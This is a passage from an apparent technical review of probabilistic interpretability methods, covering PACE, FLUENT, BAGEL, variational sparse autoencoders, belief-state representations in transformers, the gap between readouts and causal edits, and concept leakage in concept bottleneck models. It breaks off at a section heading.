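The same example includes nine other distance measures, and the choice between them can decide the result. The sums of absolute differences range from 150 to 360. In the formula, the feature with 360 gets practically all the weight, because the next highest has 340 and its weight is smaller by a factor of e^20, or about 485 million. The mean squared errors are all below 0.000003, so they give each feature a weight of almost exactly 1/6. The same perturbations can therefore appear to show one dominant feature or six nearly equal ones, even though the weights sum to one in each case.

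Alshareef and colleagues also refitted the tables after each shift to see which features affect which others. Shifting a feature changed tables in its own layer and sometimes in the next, but they were surprised to find no effect two layers later. This result follows from their procedure, which shifts the recorded intervals without rerunning the classifier. The tables for the third layer count only combinations from the second and third layers, so changing the first layer's recorded intervals cannot affect them, however strongly the first layer affects the third in the classifier itself.

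In a further experiment, Alshareef and colleagues tested adversarial images, which an attacker has altered slightly to mislead a classifier. They used two image classifiers, one with 99.38% accuracy on MNIST and one with 81.00% on CIFAR-10, and extracted three features from each of three hidden layers. They filled in the tables from 20,000 training images and applied six kinds of attack to 10,000 validation images. Every attack shifted the probabilities measurably, except in some cases with one family of attacks. The method of cutting features into intervals affected the results more than the method of extracting them.

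This shows that a few features per layer can register an attack. It is weaker evidence that the method would detect one in use, because the distances compare the attacked images with their clean originals, which a monitor would not have. Alshareef and colleagues also acknowledge that their current scheme does not relate the latent features to the classifier's decisions. In the experiment, the last of the three layers is a few layers before the output, and the Bayesian network has no variable for the class. A large weight means images would look much more or less typical if the feature changed, but the feature may still have no effect on the class.

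### PACE: explaining patches of an image

PACE (ProbAbilistic Concept Explainers), from *Probabilistic Conceptual Explainers* (Wang, Tan and Wang, 2024), includes the classifier's decision in the fitted model. It is designed for vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and represent each patch by an embedding that also reflects the rest of the image. Attention weights set how much each patch contributes to the summary the network uses to predict the class.

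PACE describes the embeddings as if the following random process had produced them:

1. Draw a list of shares for the image, θ, which says how much of the image belongs to each latent feature. The shares come from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over lists of positive numbers that sum to one.
2. For each patch, draw one feature according to these shares.
3. Draw the patch's embedding from the Gaussian distribution that belongs to this feature. Attention weights act as counts, so a patch with a weight of 0.2 in an image of 197 patches counts as about 39 patches.
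4. Draw the predicted class from a softmax whose scores depend on the proportion of patches with each feature.
5. For an image and an altered copy, draw a yes-or-no answer to whether they come from the same original. This step encourages similar explanations for both.

The transformer does not actually follow this process, but the process lets PACE use Bayes' rule to infer which features would most plausibly have produced the embeddings, attention weights and predicted class. The exact posterior is too hard to compute, so PACE approximates it with a Dirichlet distribution for each image and a list of probabilities for each patch. *Variational Language Concepts for Interpreting Foundation Language Models*, by Wang, Tan and colleagues, proposes a related method for language models such as BERT.

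The resulting explanation has three levels. For the dataset, PACE illustrates each feature with the patches whose embeddings lie closest to the centre of its Gaussian. For a single image, it gives each feature's share, and for each patch it gives assignment probabilities. In one photograph of a pincushion flower, the largest shares went to a feature found in green stems and leaves and another found in purple petals. A patch at the top belonged mainly to the first feature and a patch in the middle to the second. Wang and colleagues call the features concepts, but PACE does not name them, so a person has to work out what each feature's sample patches have in common.

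PACE's assignment probabilities sum to one for each patch, like DoLFIn's for each word. But DoLFIn computes its probabilities as part of predicting the class, whereas PACE computes them after the transformer has finished. In PACE, a value of 0.7 is the posterior probability that a patch came from a particular Gaussian, assuming that all patches came from such Gaussians. This probability is well defined within the fitted model but has no counterpart in the transformer.

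The image-level distribution also has a spread, which should show how firmly the patches determine the shares. In the published formula, its parameter for feature k is

γ_k = α_k + sum over all patches j of φ_jk × a_j

where α_k comes from the prior, φ_jk is the patch's assignment probability and a_j its attention weight. Attention weights sum to one, so all 197 patches together add only 1 to the total, although the counts in the random process add up to 197. If the α values sum to 1 and a feature has a mean share of 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.29 with the published formula but 0.04 with the full counts. The spread therefore depends heavily on how the formula scales the evidence, and none of the measures in the evaluation tests it.

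### The predicted class inside PACE's explanation

Wang and colleagues tested PACE with 100 features on ViT-Base, a standard vision transformer, using four image datasets. To measure faithfulness, they trained a logistic regression (a simple linear classifier) to predict the transformer's class from each feature's share, and measured its accuracy on test images. PACE had the highest average score, and saliency maps came second.

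| Dataset | Classes | PACE | Saliency maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured squares | 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Flowers | 102 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| Cars | 196 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Birds (CUB) | 200 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Average | | 0.72 | 0.64 |

More than three quarters of the difference in the averages comes from the flowers. The more serious problem is that PACE uses the predicted class to calculate the shares from which the logistic regression then predicts the class. In simplified form, the assignment probability of feature k for patch j is

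φ_jk ∝ (frequency of k in the image) × (fit of j to k) × exp((label term + stability term) / 197)

The label term is the feature's weight for the predicted class minus its average weight over all classes. It raises the probability of features that go with the predicted class. For new images, the paper's main text and appendix both say that PACE reuses the Gaussians fitted during training, treats the transformer's predicted class as known and infers the shares. On this description, even for test images, the logistic regression receives shares that already contain information about the class it has to predict.

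An explainer that copied the class into the shares would score 1.00 without describing anything else about the transformer. PACE does much more than copy the class, and the division by 197 limits the label's influence. In a proof about PACE's training objective, Wang and colleagues assume the weights lie between −1 and 1. If the trained weights obey this limit, the label term can change the ratio between two features' probabilities by at most exp(4/197), about 2%, in one update. However, PACE repeats the updates until they converge, and a logistic regression can pick up small but consistent differences. Inferring the test images' shares again without the label term would show how much of the score depends on it, but the paper reports no such run. The average of 0.72 therefore does not reliably measure how well the features alone predict the class.

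Other methods in the comparison may have a similar advantage. Wang and colleagues write that a typical post hoc explainer takes the predicted class as an input, and a saliency map is usually computed from the score of the class it explains. The scores may therefore be more reliable for comparing PACE with saliency maps than as absolute measures.

On the bird photographs, the logistic regression failed to recover the transformer's prediction for 44% of images, even though PACE had used that prediction. Wang and colleagues consider a score of 0.50 very high for a linear test with about 200 classes, where random guessing would be right about 0.5% of the time, and note that a non-linear test could recover more. But a user who sees only the shares would often be unable to tell which species the transformer had chosen.

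PACE was also the most stable method. When the researchers altered an image, the average relative change in PACE's shares was 0.11, compared with 0.43 for saliency maps. PACE is trained to be stable in this way. The measure also has a weakness, because an explainer that gave every image the same shares would score a perfect 0.

### FLUENT: scoring rules by the errors of their detectors

FLUENT, the November 2026 method that matches images to rules written by experts, models the errors of a classifier and of separate concept detectors instead of hidden layers. Mirhaji and colleagues count how often each detector reports a concept when it is present and when it is absent, how often the classifier gives each label to each true class, and how common each concept is. They score a rule as follows:

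score = P(observed label | rule's class) × (sum over all concept states that satisfy the rule of the product of P(detector output | state) × P(state))

The product covers only the concepts that the rule mentions. As the first section explained, the rules do not reconstruct the classifier's decision, and the confidences are not posterior probabilities. The second point can change which rule wins, as an invented photograph and the three bee rules show:

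- **Bumble bee:** a fuzzy body and no dense hair on the hind legs.
- **Hairy leg bee:** a fuzzy body and dense hair on the hind legs.
- **Green metallic sweat bee:** pollen on the hind legs, a green head and thorax, no fuzzy body and no dense hair on the hind legs.

Suppose every detector is right 90% of the time, every concept is present in half of all photographs, and the classifier gives the correct label with probability 0.9 and each wrong label with probability 0.05. The classifier labels one photograph "green metallic sweat bee". The detectors report pollen, a green head and no dense hair, but also a fuzzy body.

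| Rule | FLUENT's confidence | Posterior given all four detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Bumble bee | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| Green metallic sweat bee | 0.27 | 0.59 |
| Hairy leg bee | 0.07 | 0.04 |

FLUENT would choose the bumble bee rule, although the label and two detectors favour the sweat bee. The bumble bee rule does not include pollen or a green head, so its score omits the outputs of those detectors. The full posterior includes them for every rule and favours the sweat bee. Mirhaji and colleagues derive this posterior in their appendix, but their experiments use the shorter score.

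They tested FLUENT with 12 pretrained image networks on 300 synthetic images and 600 photographs of bees. Four of the results show how the chosen rule can differ from the classifier.

| Images and network | Classifier's label correct | Rule's class correct | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, ResNet-50 | 39.0% | 85.3% | 0.634 |
| Synthetic, ViT-B/16 | 99.7% | 99.7% | 0.935 |
| Bees, ConvNeXt V2-L | 99.7% | 85.8% | 0.967 |
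| Bees, Swin-B | 99.7% | 98.2% | 0.947 |

With ResNet-50, the rules identified the class of the synthetic images far better than the classifier did, but many of them were wrong as explanations of the classifier. For at least 46% of the images, the rule was correct and the classifier was not, so the rule supported a class that the classifier had not chosen. With ConvNeXt on bees, the classifier was correct and the rule was not for at least 13.9% of photographs.

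The bee results have further limits. All 600 test photographs were also among the 8,125 images from which Mirhaji and colleagues estimated the classifier's error rates. Each photograph's correct concepts came from a template for its group of bees, so every sweat bee counted as carrying pollen whether or not any was visible. Mean confidence was higher for networks with more accurate rules, but Mirhaji and colleagues stress that this does not establish calibration. ConvNeXt had the highest mean confidence of the four networks, 0.967, although only 85.8% of its rules were correct.

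### BAGEL: tracing concepts through the layers

BAGEL (Chorna, Tarelkina and colleagues, 2025, *Concept-Based Mechanistic Interpretability Using Structured Knowledge Graphs*) compares how often a concept accompanies a class in the training data with how strongly each layer links the two. The researchers train a logistic regression for every concept and layer to detect the concept from the layer's activations. They average its outputs over all images of a class and call the result p(concept | class) for that layer. In a graph of classes and concepts, a connection is red if the layer's probability is at least 0.5 while the frequency in the dataset is lower. In a network that distinguishes huskies from wolves, "forest", "mountain" and "wood" had red connections, and the researchers suggest that the network may associate these backgrounds with one of the classes.

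A red connection may also result from how the detectors are trained. Chorna and colleagues give rare and common outcomes equal total weight in training, so each detector behaves as if its concept occurred in half of all images. If a concept occurs in 10% of images and the layer contains no information about it, the detector's output is 0.5 instead of 0.1. At the same frequency, an output that should be 0.2 becomes 0.69. Unless someone corrects for this, the average is inaccurate as a frequency, and a rare concept can get a red connection even if the network has added nothing to the pattern in the data.

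Chorna and colleagues warn that detecting a concept in a layer does not confirm that the network uses it to make decisions. They evaluate BAGEL by how many of the dataset's most biased concepts it finds, but concede that these biases may not affect the network.

### What a good fit establishes

A fitted model that predicts activations and decisions well for new inputs is an accurate summary of the classifier's behaviour on inputs of that kind. This can justify using the model to spot unusual images or to describe what the layers encode. A poor fit is a good reason to distrust the explanation. Published evaluations do not always measure fit directly. For example, Wang and colleagues do not report how well PACE's Gaussians predict the embeddings of new photographs.

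Even a perfect fit does not show which features the classifier uses. For the black-footed albatross, PACE's three main features were ocean backgrounds, brown feathers and long wings, and Wang and colleagues describe them as crucial for classifying the species. However, two transformers could be identical except for the last step, which turns the final summary into a class. Both encode ocean and long wings, but one classifies albatrosses by the ocean and the other by the wings. If every albatross in the dataset has long wings and an ocean background, and no other bird has either, the two transformers can produce the same embeddings, attention weights and predictions for every photograph. PACE would then give the same explanations for both, as would any other method that relies only on these data, even though the transformers use different features.

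Fitting explanations to more varied data helps, but it does not remove the problem. A photograph of an albatross on a lawn would make the two transformers disagree, and a model fitted to such data could distinguish them. But with many features, there are too many combinations to collect. A network may also encode the same property in two places and use only one of them. Researchers would then have to change one copy inside the network to find out which one it uses, because the two copies agree on every possible input.

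A fitted explanation can at least include a measure of uncertainty about the features' roles. Suppose an explanation approximates the albatross score as w_1 × ocean + w_2 × wings. If the two concepts always occur together, the data determine only the sum of the weights, say 2. An ordinary fit might give weights of 2 and 0, or 1 and 1, without any sign that other values fit equally well. A Bayesian fit starts with a prior for each weight, such as a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With that prior, the posterior for each weight has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.71, so each weight has about an 8% probability of being negative.

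This spread reflects uncertainty about how much each feature contributes to the classifier's score, whereas the feature uncertainty of a model such as ProbCBM concerns the input. The spread may remain even when the classifier detects both the ocean and the wings with complete confidence. Another thousand photographs of albatrosses over the ocean would not reduce it, but a few of albatrosses on land would.

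## Distributions inside language models

A language model outputs a probability distribution over the next token of a text. To predict well, it may also have to encode the probabilities of hidden facts about the text, such as whether a reviewer is still praising a film or has begun to complain. Some researchers calculate the probabilities an ideal predictor would need and then test whether a model's activations encode them. Others, as in PACE, use an auxiliary network to impose a distribution on the activations, so the probabilities belong to that network rather than to the language model.

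### Sampling the features of a sparse autoencoder

Single entries in a language model's activations rarely correspond to single properties of the text. A network can encode more features than it has entries by letting the features overlap, which researchers call superposition. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to undo the overlap. It turns an activation vector x into a longer list of feature values f, sets most of them to zero, and reconstructs x from the rest:

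f = ReLU(W_enc (x − b_dec) + b_enc)

reconstruction of x = W_dec TopK(f) + b_dec

Training adjusts the weights W and the constants b to make the reconstruction as close as possible to x. The Top-K rule keeps the k largest values and replaces the others with zero. With k = 2, the values 3.1, 0.2, 2.4 and 0.9 become 3.1, 0, 2.4 and 0. Once someone has worked out what the remaining features stand for, their values describe what the model encodes at that token and how strongly, but these values are not probabilities.

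A variational SAE replaces each feature's value with a Gaussian distribution. Its encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for every feature, draws a random value

z = μ + σ × ε, with ε ~ Normal(0, 1)

and applies Top-K to the drawn values, ranked by size. A penalty with weight β keeps each Gaussian close to the prior, Normal(0, 1). The noise limits how much information a feature can carry. The hope was that training would therefore merge nearly identical features into more general ones.

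Baker and Li (2025), in *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this idea on GELU-1L, a single-layer language model. The results below come from their November 2026 revision. Their SAEs turned activations of 512 numbers into 2,048 features and kept k = 256 of them. For most comparisons, they trained each configuration 13 times.

Public implementations fix σ at 1 and then skip the sampling. The penalty, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, reduces to half the sum of the squared means:

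KL = ½ (μ_1² + μ_2² + …)

This is an L2 penalty, a standard way to discourage large values, so the "variational" SAE is an ordinary Top-K SAE with one extra term. Baker and Li trained both versions and got different results until they matched five details of the code, such as the scale of the initial weights.

When the network learned σ and sampled, its reconstructions explained only 0.329 of the variance in the activations, compared with 0.900 for the ordinary SAE. Removing the KL penalty raised this only to 0.351, so the noise caused nearly all of the drop.

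The noise is harmful because it can change which features fall above the Top-K cutoff and are kept. In an ordinary trained SAE, the median gap between the 256th and 257th largest values was 0.0001. The smallest noise that the variational version allows has a standard deviation of 0.0498. If these two features have means that differ by 0.0001 and each receives independent noise of this size, the noise reverses their order, and so changes which one is kept, 49.9% of the time. Many other features are also close enough to the cutoff for the noise to move them across it.

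Baker and Li measured the instability by passing the same token through the encoder twice and calculating the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of features selected both times divided by the number selected at least once. The last column of the table converts this overlap into an approximate number of shared features.

| Initial σ | Variance explained | Jaccard overlap | Features shared, out of 256 |
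|---|---|---|---|
| 0.607 | 0.25 | 0.075 | 36 |
| 0.223 | 0.47 | 0.109 | 50 |
| 0.050 | 0.75 | 0.292 | 116 |
| Two random selections | – | 0.067 | 32 |

A user who ran the explanation twice would see two largely different lists of features, even though the text and the language model's activations were identical. In one network with an initial σ of 0.223, the encoder gave 24% of the selected features a mean of exactly zero, so they were in the list only because of the noise.

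Because x is fixed for a given text, σ does not measure the language model's uncertainty about anything, and there is no true spread to compare σ with.

The size of the effect may differ in other SAEs. Baker and Li tested one small model at one layer, with one dictionary size and one value of k. Their k keeps an eighth of all features, and a smaller k would place the cutoff among larger values, which may be further apart. But any Top-K list becomes unstable if the noise exceeds the gaps around the cutoff.

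Baker and Li also tried JumpReLU, which gives each feature its own learned threshold instead of keeping a fixed number of features active. At comparable numbers of active features, the overlap was about 0.71 or 0.72. However, with high noise the number of active features drifted, falling from a target of 256 to 122 in the worst case. They suggest putting the noise into the decision to select a feature, or using a prior that gives a positive probability to a value of exactly zero. With such a prior, a feature could have a probability of being present as well as a distribution over its strength.

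### A belief state calculated by hand

A hidden Markov model generates a sequence from a state that nobody observes. Suppose a reader sees the words of a review but not the reviewer's state, which is either praising or complaining and has a 10% chance of switching after each word. While praising, the reviewer chooses a positive word 80% of the time and a negative word otherwise. While complaining, the proportions are reversed.

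The belief state is the probability distribution over the hidden states, given the words so far. At the start, each state has a probability of 0.5. Suppose the first word is "wonderful":

1. Multiply each state's probability by the probability of a positive word in that state. This gives 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 for praising and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 for complaining.
2. Divide by the total, 0.50, to get 0.8 and 0.2.
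3. Allow for a switch before the next word. The probability of praising becomes 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

If the second word is "boring", the products are 0.74 × 0.2 = 0.148 and 0.26 × 0.8 = 0.208. Dividing each by their total gives 0.416 and 0.584, and allowing for a switch gives 0.43 and 0.57.

| Words so far | P(praising) | P(complaining) | P(next word is positive) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
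| "wonderful" | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.64 |
| "wonderful", "boring" | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.46 |

If the same two words appeared in the opposite order, the probability of praising would be 0.57, because the more recent word has more influence. The belief state contains all the information the words provide about the rest of the sequence, so an ideal predictor could discard the words and keep only these two numbers.

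Belief states can also be represented as points in a shape called a simplex. With two hidden states, the simplex is a line segment whose ends represent certainty about one state or the other. With three, it is a triangle, and each corner represents certainty about one state.

### The belief simplex in small transformers

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked for belief states in transformers trained only to predict the next token. They generated the training data from hidden Markov models, so they could calculate the correct belief about the hidden state for every input. One model, Mess3, has three hidden states and produces the letters A, B and C. It stays in the same state 90% of the time, and each state produces its own letter 85% of the time. Its possible beliefs form a fractal inside the triangle of probability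 distributions over the three states, because they come from repeatedly applying the same three updates, one for each letter.

Each transformer had four layers and a residual stream of 64 numbers. The residual stream is the running vector that every layer reads and adds to. Shai and colleagues used linear regression to find weights W and constants c such that

belief ≈ W × activations + c

When they plotted the right-hand side for the final layer, the fractal appeared. They ran several controls because a linear map from 64 numbers to a triangle might seem flexible enough to produce any picture. Weights fitted to 20% of the inputs worked about as well on the other 80%. When they randomly shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the regression placed every point near the centre of the triangle. The error also fell gradually during training, which suggests that the match was not just a product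 of the architecture.

In Mess3, a belief contains much the same information as a prediction of the next letter. The two differ more in the second process, RRXOR, which produces two random bits and then a third that is 1 only if the first two differ. Knowing the first bit doesn't help an observer predict the second, but the observer must remember it to predict the third. RRXOR has 36 belief states, many with identical next-token predictions. The distances between the transformer's representations matched the distances between the correct beliefs closely (R² = 0.95) and those between next-token predictions poorly (R² = 0.31). The regression succeeded only when it combined the activations of all layers, because no single layer contained the whole belief.

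Later papers examine how transformers compute these representations. Attention lets a transformer draw on all earlier tokens at once, so it does not update one token at a time like the reader in the example. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) found that in a transformer trained on Mess3, the attention step produces a fractal different from the correct one, which appears only in the final output.

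Intermediate estimates can be even cruder. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) analysed 45 small transformers that infer a hidden cause from its effects. After attention, the belief took three values, whereas the correct belief takes five. These values showed which way the evidence pointed or whether it cancelled out, but not how much evidence there was.

Natural language also has far more hidden states than a model has room for. A distribution over all combinations of ten yes-or-no facts takes 1,023 independent numbers, but one probability for each fact takes only ten. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) found that transformers use the compact form, with a separate subspace for each factor, when the factors are independent given the text so far. Early in training, the transformers tended to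 use this form even when the factors were dependent. When factors are dependent, the compact form loses information, just as a standard concept bottleneck model loses the connection between earrings and necklaces.

### Concepts as log posteriors

Nobody knows the hidden process behind natural text, so researchers cannot calculate its correct belief states. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, instead derive from general assumptions what a language model's activations should encode. They treat each concept, such as tense or sentiment, as a hidden variable z_i that influences both the context x and the next token. Their theorem concerns f(x), the representation from which the model predicts:

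f(x) ≈ A × [log p(z_1 | x), …, log p(z_ℓ | x)] + b

Here A is a matrix of weights, b is a constant vector, and each log p(z_i | x) lists the log posteriors of all of concept i's possible values. The activations would therefore be an approximately linear mixture of log concept probabilities.

The logarithms come from the softmax, which makes the difference between two tokens' scores equal to the log of the ratio of their probabilities. The scores are linear in f(x), so with enough different tokens, one can solve for f(x) from these log ratios. The theorem then expresses the ratios approximately in terms of the posteriors of the separate concepts.

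The result requires three conditions. The vocabulary must contain enough tokens whose weight vectors differ in enough directions, which Liu and colleagues consider a mild requirement. The distribution over concepts must not change much from one next token to another. The context x must leave almost no doubt about the concepts z, meaning that the entropy of z given x is close to zero.

Because of the last condition, the theorem does not cover ambiguous cases, where a probability would be most informative to a user. For example, a yes-or-no concept with a probability of 0.7 has an entropy of 0.61, close to the maximum of 0.69.

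Liu and colleagues turn the theorem into a method, ConCA, which resembles an SAE. Its encoder has no ReLU, because log probabilities are never positive and ReLU would set them all to zero. It also applies the sparsity penalty to the exponentials of the feature values, because a log posterior of zero means a concept is certain, not absent. In practice, the researchers replace the exponential with smoother functions that are easier to train. The architecture does not keep the feature values at or below zero or make the probabilities of a concept's alternatives sum to one, so a user cannot just exponentiate a value and read the result as a probability.

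To test ConCA, Liu and colleagues used 27 sets of word pairs that differ in a single concept. For each concept, they trained a linear classifier to estimate the log posterior and compared the estimate with ConCA's features. In models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, the best version of ConCA reached average correlations of about 0.70 to 0.80, compared with 0.60 to 0.70 for SAEs. Across 113 datasets, classifiers trained on few examples often did better with ConCA features than with SAE features, but the differences were not statistically significant. On eight datasets with altered inputs, such as text with random extra letters, ConCA did better in nearly all cases.

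These tests support ConCA as a way to extract features more than they support the theorem. The reference values were linear estimates that Liu and colleagues justified with the theorem, so they are not independent measurements of the true posteriors. Correlation also ignores scale. If a feature equalled half the true log posterior, the correlation would be perfect, but a true probability of 0.49 would be estimated as 0.70. Checking the probabilities would require a calibration test, which the published comparison does not include.

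The theorem also describes a different geometry from the one Shai and colleagues found. If activations are linear in probabilities, a fall from 0.50 to 0.25 moves them 25 times as far as a fall from 0.02 to 0.01. If they are linear in log probabilities, both falls move them equally far, because each halves the probability. Over a narrow range of probabilities, the two geometries are hard to tell apart.

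*The Shape of Beliefs* (Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that any single linear map is enough. Given long lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution, Llama-3.2-1B learned to predict numbers with about the right mean and spread. As the mean varied from 300 to 700, the model's activations followed a curve. Moving the activations in a straight line from the representation of 300 towards that of 700 shifted the predicted mean but made the predicted distribution much too wide. Moving them along the curve largely preserved the distribution's shape.

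### When a readout works but an edit does not

A successful linear readout shows that a fixed weighted sum of the activations approximates the belief, so the information is present in a simple form. But the later layers may not use that sum, and the network may not even have learned to compute it.

*Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) compared readouts from trained transformers with readouts from untrained transformers and from the last four symbols alone, using data from hidden Markov models with four states and six symbols. In the easiest version, where the symbols revealed most about the state, the average KL divergence from the correct belief was 0.029 for trained transformers, 0.032 for untrained ones and 0.027 for the last four symbols. In a harder version, the values were 0.025, 0.025 and 0.011. Even random weights pass on recent symbols, and those symbols contain most of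 the evidence about the current state. A good fit without this comparison is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned to track beliefs. Untrained networks do not always match trained ones, however, since Shai and colleagues saw the error fall during training.

Researchers have to change a belief to find out whether a network uses it. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) changed beliefs in the Mess3 transformer trained by Shai and colleagues. They chose a new belief, altered the activations just enough for the readout to show it, and compared the network's output with the letter probabilities that the new belief implies. They tested ordinary regression, ridge regression (which penalises large weights) and Distributed Alignment Search, which chooses directions by training on the effects of edits. The table shows mean squared errors.

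| Method | Error in reading the belief | Error in the output after an edit |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.0001 | 0.214 |
| Ridge regression | 0.0040 | 0.0020 |
| Distributed Alignment Search | 0.0032 | 0.0019 |

Ordinary regression read the belief almost perfectly, but edits based on it had practically no effect. Emneby and colleagues trace this to the weight that regression gives to each independent direction in the activations:

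weight = covariance with the belief / (variance of the direction + penalty)

Suppose one direction has a variance of 4 and a covariance of 1 with the belief, and a second has a variance of 0.0001 and a covariance of 0.001. Without a penalty, their readout weights are 0.25 and 10, so the smallest edit that changes the reading runs almost entirely along the second direction, which the network may not use. A penalty of 0.1 changes the weights to 0.24 and 0.01, and the edit then runs almost entirely along the first. In the Mess3 transformer, a single direction with almost no variance held 91.5% of the squared weight in the ordinary readout.

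For Mess3, testing the readout on new data would not have exposed the problem. Ordinary regression still read the belief about ten times more accurately than ridge regression on held-out sequences, yet its edits still had no effect. Edits followed a similar pattern in Llama-2-7B, a larger language model, when the target was a person's year of birth, but there ordinary regression was less accurate than ridge regression on new data.

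The ridge result is evidence that the Mess3 transformer's output depends on directions that encode the belief. It is less clear that the network computes with a belief, because the edits came after the last layer, just before the output step. In Mess3, the probabilities of the next letter also determine the belief exactly, so an edit there cannot distinguish a belief from a next-letter prediction. RRXOR would allow this distinction, but Emneby and colleagues did not test it.

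X made a coarser edit, replacing the activation at one position with the average activation for a chosen hidden state. In the easiest version, this reduced the divergence between the output and that state's symbol probabilities from 0.785 to 0.323, while using the average for a wrong state raised it to 0.938. The effect was no longer selective when the symbols revealed little about the state.

### Beliefs in pretrained language models

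Pretrained language models can also predict sequences from hidden Markov models that they first encounter in a prompt. Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, read the ideal observer's belief from the activations of Qwen-3-1.7B. They then ran the model on one sequence while inserting information from another sequence that led to a different belief. At one position, they replaced the whole activation vector, only its main components, or only as much as was necessary to change the readout to the other belief. In the middle and later layers, all three changes could shift the prediction towards the one the other belief implied.

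In the first three layers, the readout was also accurate when prediction required evidence from a long stretch of text, but even replacing the whole vector did not shift the prediction. This is probably because later layers can still gather the original evidence from earlier positions, which the edit leaves unchanged. In another model, OLMo-2-1B, the belief was easy to read, but no replacement worked at any layer. This model also predicted the sequences less well.

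Dai and colleagues conclude that language models do not carry out exact Bayesian updating. Among the candidates they tested, predictions from a weighted combination of the last few symbols had the strongest causal effect overall. This is consistent with the successful edits, because recent symbols often determine most of the correct belief. An approximation that ignores older symbols can therefore resemble the belief closely and still guide the output. *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) summarises a September 2026 paper by Balcells and colleagues, which likewise found that open language models form belief geometry from a prompt and use it causally.

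Fine-tuning can make a model's decisions much less sensitive to a hidden variable while leaving its belief about that variable almost as readable as before. Li and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences with two hidden variables, then fine-tuned them on a task that depended on only one. They tested whether decisions still used the other variable by swapping histories that differed only in the evidence about it, which requires no readout. After supervised fine-tuning, the part of the belief about the unneeded variable that affects next-token predictions was 98% as readable as before, but the decisions' sensitivity to that variable had fallen to 15% of its original level. Reinforcement learning with a strong penalty for departing from the original model earned the same reward but kept the sensitivity at 100%.

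Li and colleagues avoid ridge regression for their readouts, while Emneby and colleagues recommend it, because the two groups are measuring different things. Li and colleagues shrank the part of an activation pattern that encoded the belief to 3% of its size and adjusted the next step to keep the result the same. Ordinary regression still explained 95% of the variation, but ridge regression explained only 14%, because reading a small signal requires large weights, which ridge regression penalizes. Ordinary regression is therefore better for detecting whether information is present, while ridge regression is better for finding a direction to edit, provided that researchers choose the penalty based on the effects of the edits.

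In three Qwen models, the best R² for reading the belief changed by at most 0.05 after the developer's further training. That stability alone does not show that the models' decisions still depend on the belief.

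## Whether the probabilities describe the network's reasoning

Someone who reads that a feature supports a class with probability 0.7 will usually take the number as part of an account of how the network decided. That reading depends on an argument:

1. The probabilities in the explanation are correct.
2. The features mean what the explanation says they mean.
3. The network decides by way of those features.
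4. Therefore, the explanation shows how the network decided.

Calibration tests, exact Bayesian updates and careful counts support only the first premise. The second and third can be false even if every probability is correct.

### A presence probability that carries the class

Suppose a soft concept bottleneck model classifies photographs as cats or dogs using a single concept, "visible fur". Fur is visible in 62.5% of the photographs of each animal, so whether it is visible does not help distinguish them. The model nevertheless gives the concept a probability p of 0.61 for every cat and 0.64 for every dog. Its head calculates the log odds of "dog" as 200 × (p − 0.625), which is −3 for cats and 3 for dogs. The output for "dog" is therefore 0.05 for cats and 0.95 for dogs, so the model classifies every photograph correctly.

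Both presence probabilities are within 1.5 percentage points of the true frequency, so a calibration test would show little error. A user would take either one to mean "there is probably some fur". But the class depends entirely on the second decimal place, which has nothing to do with fur. This is an example of leakage, where a concept's value carries information about the class that isn't part of the concept's meaning.

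Training can encourage leakage because moving the probability from 0.625 to 0.61 or 0.64 raises the average concept loss by only about 0.0005, while the class loss falls from 0.69 to 0.05. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) describes a similar code with two concepts. A network might rate "fur" slightly above "tail" for cats and slightly below it for dogs, although both animals have fur and a tail.

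Margeloiu, Ashman and Bhatt had noticed the problem a year earlier, in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021). Using post hoc methods, they found that the concept predictions did not respond to anything in the images that matched the concepts' meanings. They suspected the cause was joint training, in which the concept predictor also learns from errors in predicting the final class.

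Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that leakage also occurs without joint training. They took images of handwritten digits, removed all the 4s and 5s, and trained a network on the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5". They then froze this network and trained a second one to tell odd digits from even ones using only the two probabilities. Both concepts were false for every image, so the correct labels would have allowed only guessing, but the second network was right 69% of the time. The probability of "is a 4" depends on how close the first network comes to classifying an image as a 4, so it also carries information about the shapes of other digits.

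*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) helps explain these results by distinguishing between sufficient and minimal representations. A representation is sufficient for a concept if it holds all the information about that concept, and minimal if it holds nothing else. Training on concept labels rewards sufficiency, but it doesn't penalise a network for storing other information in the number that represents the concept.

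In *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026) reveal leakage by exchanging parts between networks. They trained several networks on synthetic pictures of coloured shapes, with ten concepts and five classes, then connected one network's concept detector to another's head. If the concept "red" represents red in both networks, the exchange should not harm performance.

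| Weight of the concept labels in training | Correct class, own detector | Correct class, another network's detector | Agreement with the true concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.6% | 20.5% | 51.6% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 26.1% | 56.6% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 98.5% |

With the lowest weight, the networks classified almost perfectly using concept predictions that were correct about half the time. Each detector and its head had learned an encoding specific to their network, so accuracy fell to chance when a head received another network's encoding.

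### What hard concepts cost

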